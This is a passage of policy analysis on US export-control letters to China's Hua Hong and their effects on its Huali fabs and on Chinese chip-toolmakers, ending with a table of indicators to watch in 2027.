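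The claim that the Hua Hong letters cause global disruption is weak, because the industry association SEMI expected worldwide sales of chip equipment to grow 23% to a record $165.9 billion in 2026. The complaint that they harm Chinese companies is stronger. Fab 6 also makes 28 and 22 nm chips for customers who may have no connection to Huawei, and those customers could lose supply if Huali takes machines from that line. Hua Hong also can't see or answer the evidence against it, because Washington has published neither the letters nor its reasons.

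Another objection is that controls help Chinese toolmakers by forcing Chinese fabs to buy from them. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that reached this conclusion. Sales figures fit the argument. China Daily reports that three Chinese companies were among the world's 20 largest toolmakers in 2025, up from one in 2022. By the end of June 2026, AMEC had more than 8,800 processing chambers in use on over 220 production lines, according to Yicai.

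Controls since 2022 have probably sped up Chinese toolmaking, because fabs had little reason to test new Chinese machines while they could buy proven American ones. But subsidies, rapid fab construction and the requirement to buy half of new equipment domestically would also have increased sales of Chinese tools. Much of the growth in sales probably came from plants making older chips, since processes of 22 nm and above account for about 90% of China's chipmaking capacity, according to Bai.

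The April letters didn't cause Chinese toolmakers' growth before 2026, but they may give those companies a customer that needs 7 nm tools and can't buy American ones. If that produces a good Chinese inspection tool by 2030, the letters will have delayed output only briefly, with the serious drawback of having helped a Chinese competitor. If inspection remains a bottleneck, they will have held back Fab 8a for years.

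### Signs to watch for

Several kinds of evidence could show during 2027 which outcome is occurring. Each is easy to misread.

| Sign | Where it would appear | What it would suggest | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory identifies a 7 nm chip from Huali | TechInsights or SemiAnalysis teardowns | Fab 6's line works | One chip doesn't prove volume production, and a chip made on a process licensed from SMIC could look like SMIC's own |
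| Biren or Huawei ships many more AI chips | Company accounts and product launches | A second supplier is adding capacity | SMIC may have made the extra chips, or memory supply may have improved |
| A toolmaker reports lost sales or cancelled orders | Quarterly filings and earnings calls | The letters blocked tools that Hua Hong wanted | The figure may cover several Chinese customers |
| China's share of toolmakers' revenue falls | Regional sales tables | Chinese fabs are buying fewer American tools | The share also falls if sales to China stay flat while AI demand raises sales elsewhere |
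| Japanese and Dutch tool shipments to Shanghai rise | Customs data | Huali is replacing American tools | SMIC and other chipmakers also have fabs in Shanghai |
| Hua Hong orders Chinese inspection tools | Tender notices and toolmakers' accounts | Chinese suppliers are closing the most important gap | The tools may be for 28 nm or older chips |
| Huali Integrated rents or buys tools from Huali Micro | Hua Hong Grace's exchange filings | Fab 6 is short of machines | The filings cover only dealings with the listed company |
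| Tools arrive at the Kangqiao site | Permits, job advertisements and satellite images | Fab 8a is going ahead | An ordinary 28 nm plant would look much the same from outside |
| Hua Hong Grace reports record revenue | Its quarterly results | The group's older chips are selling well | The listed company doesn't appear to own either plant |
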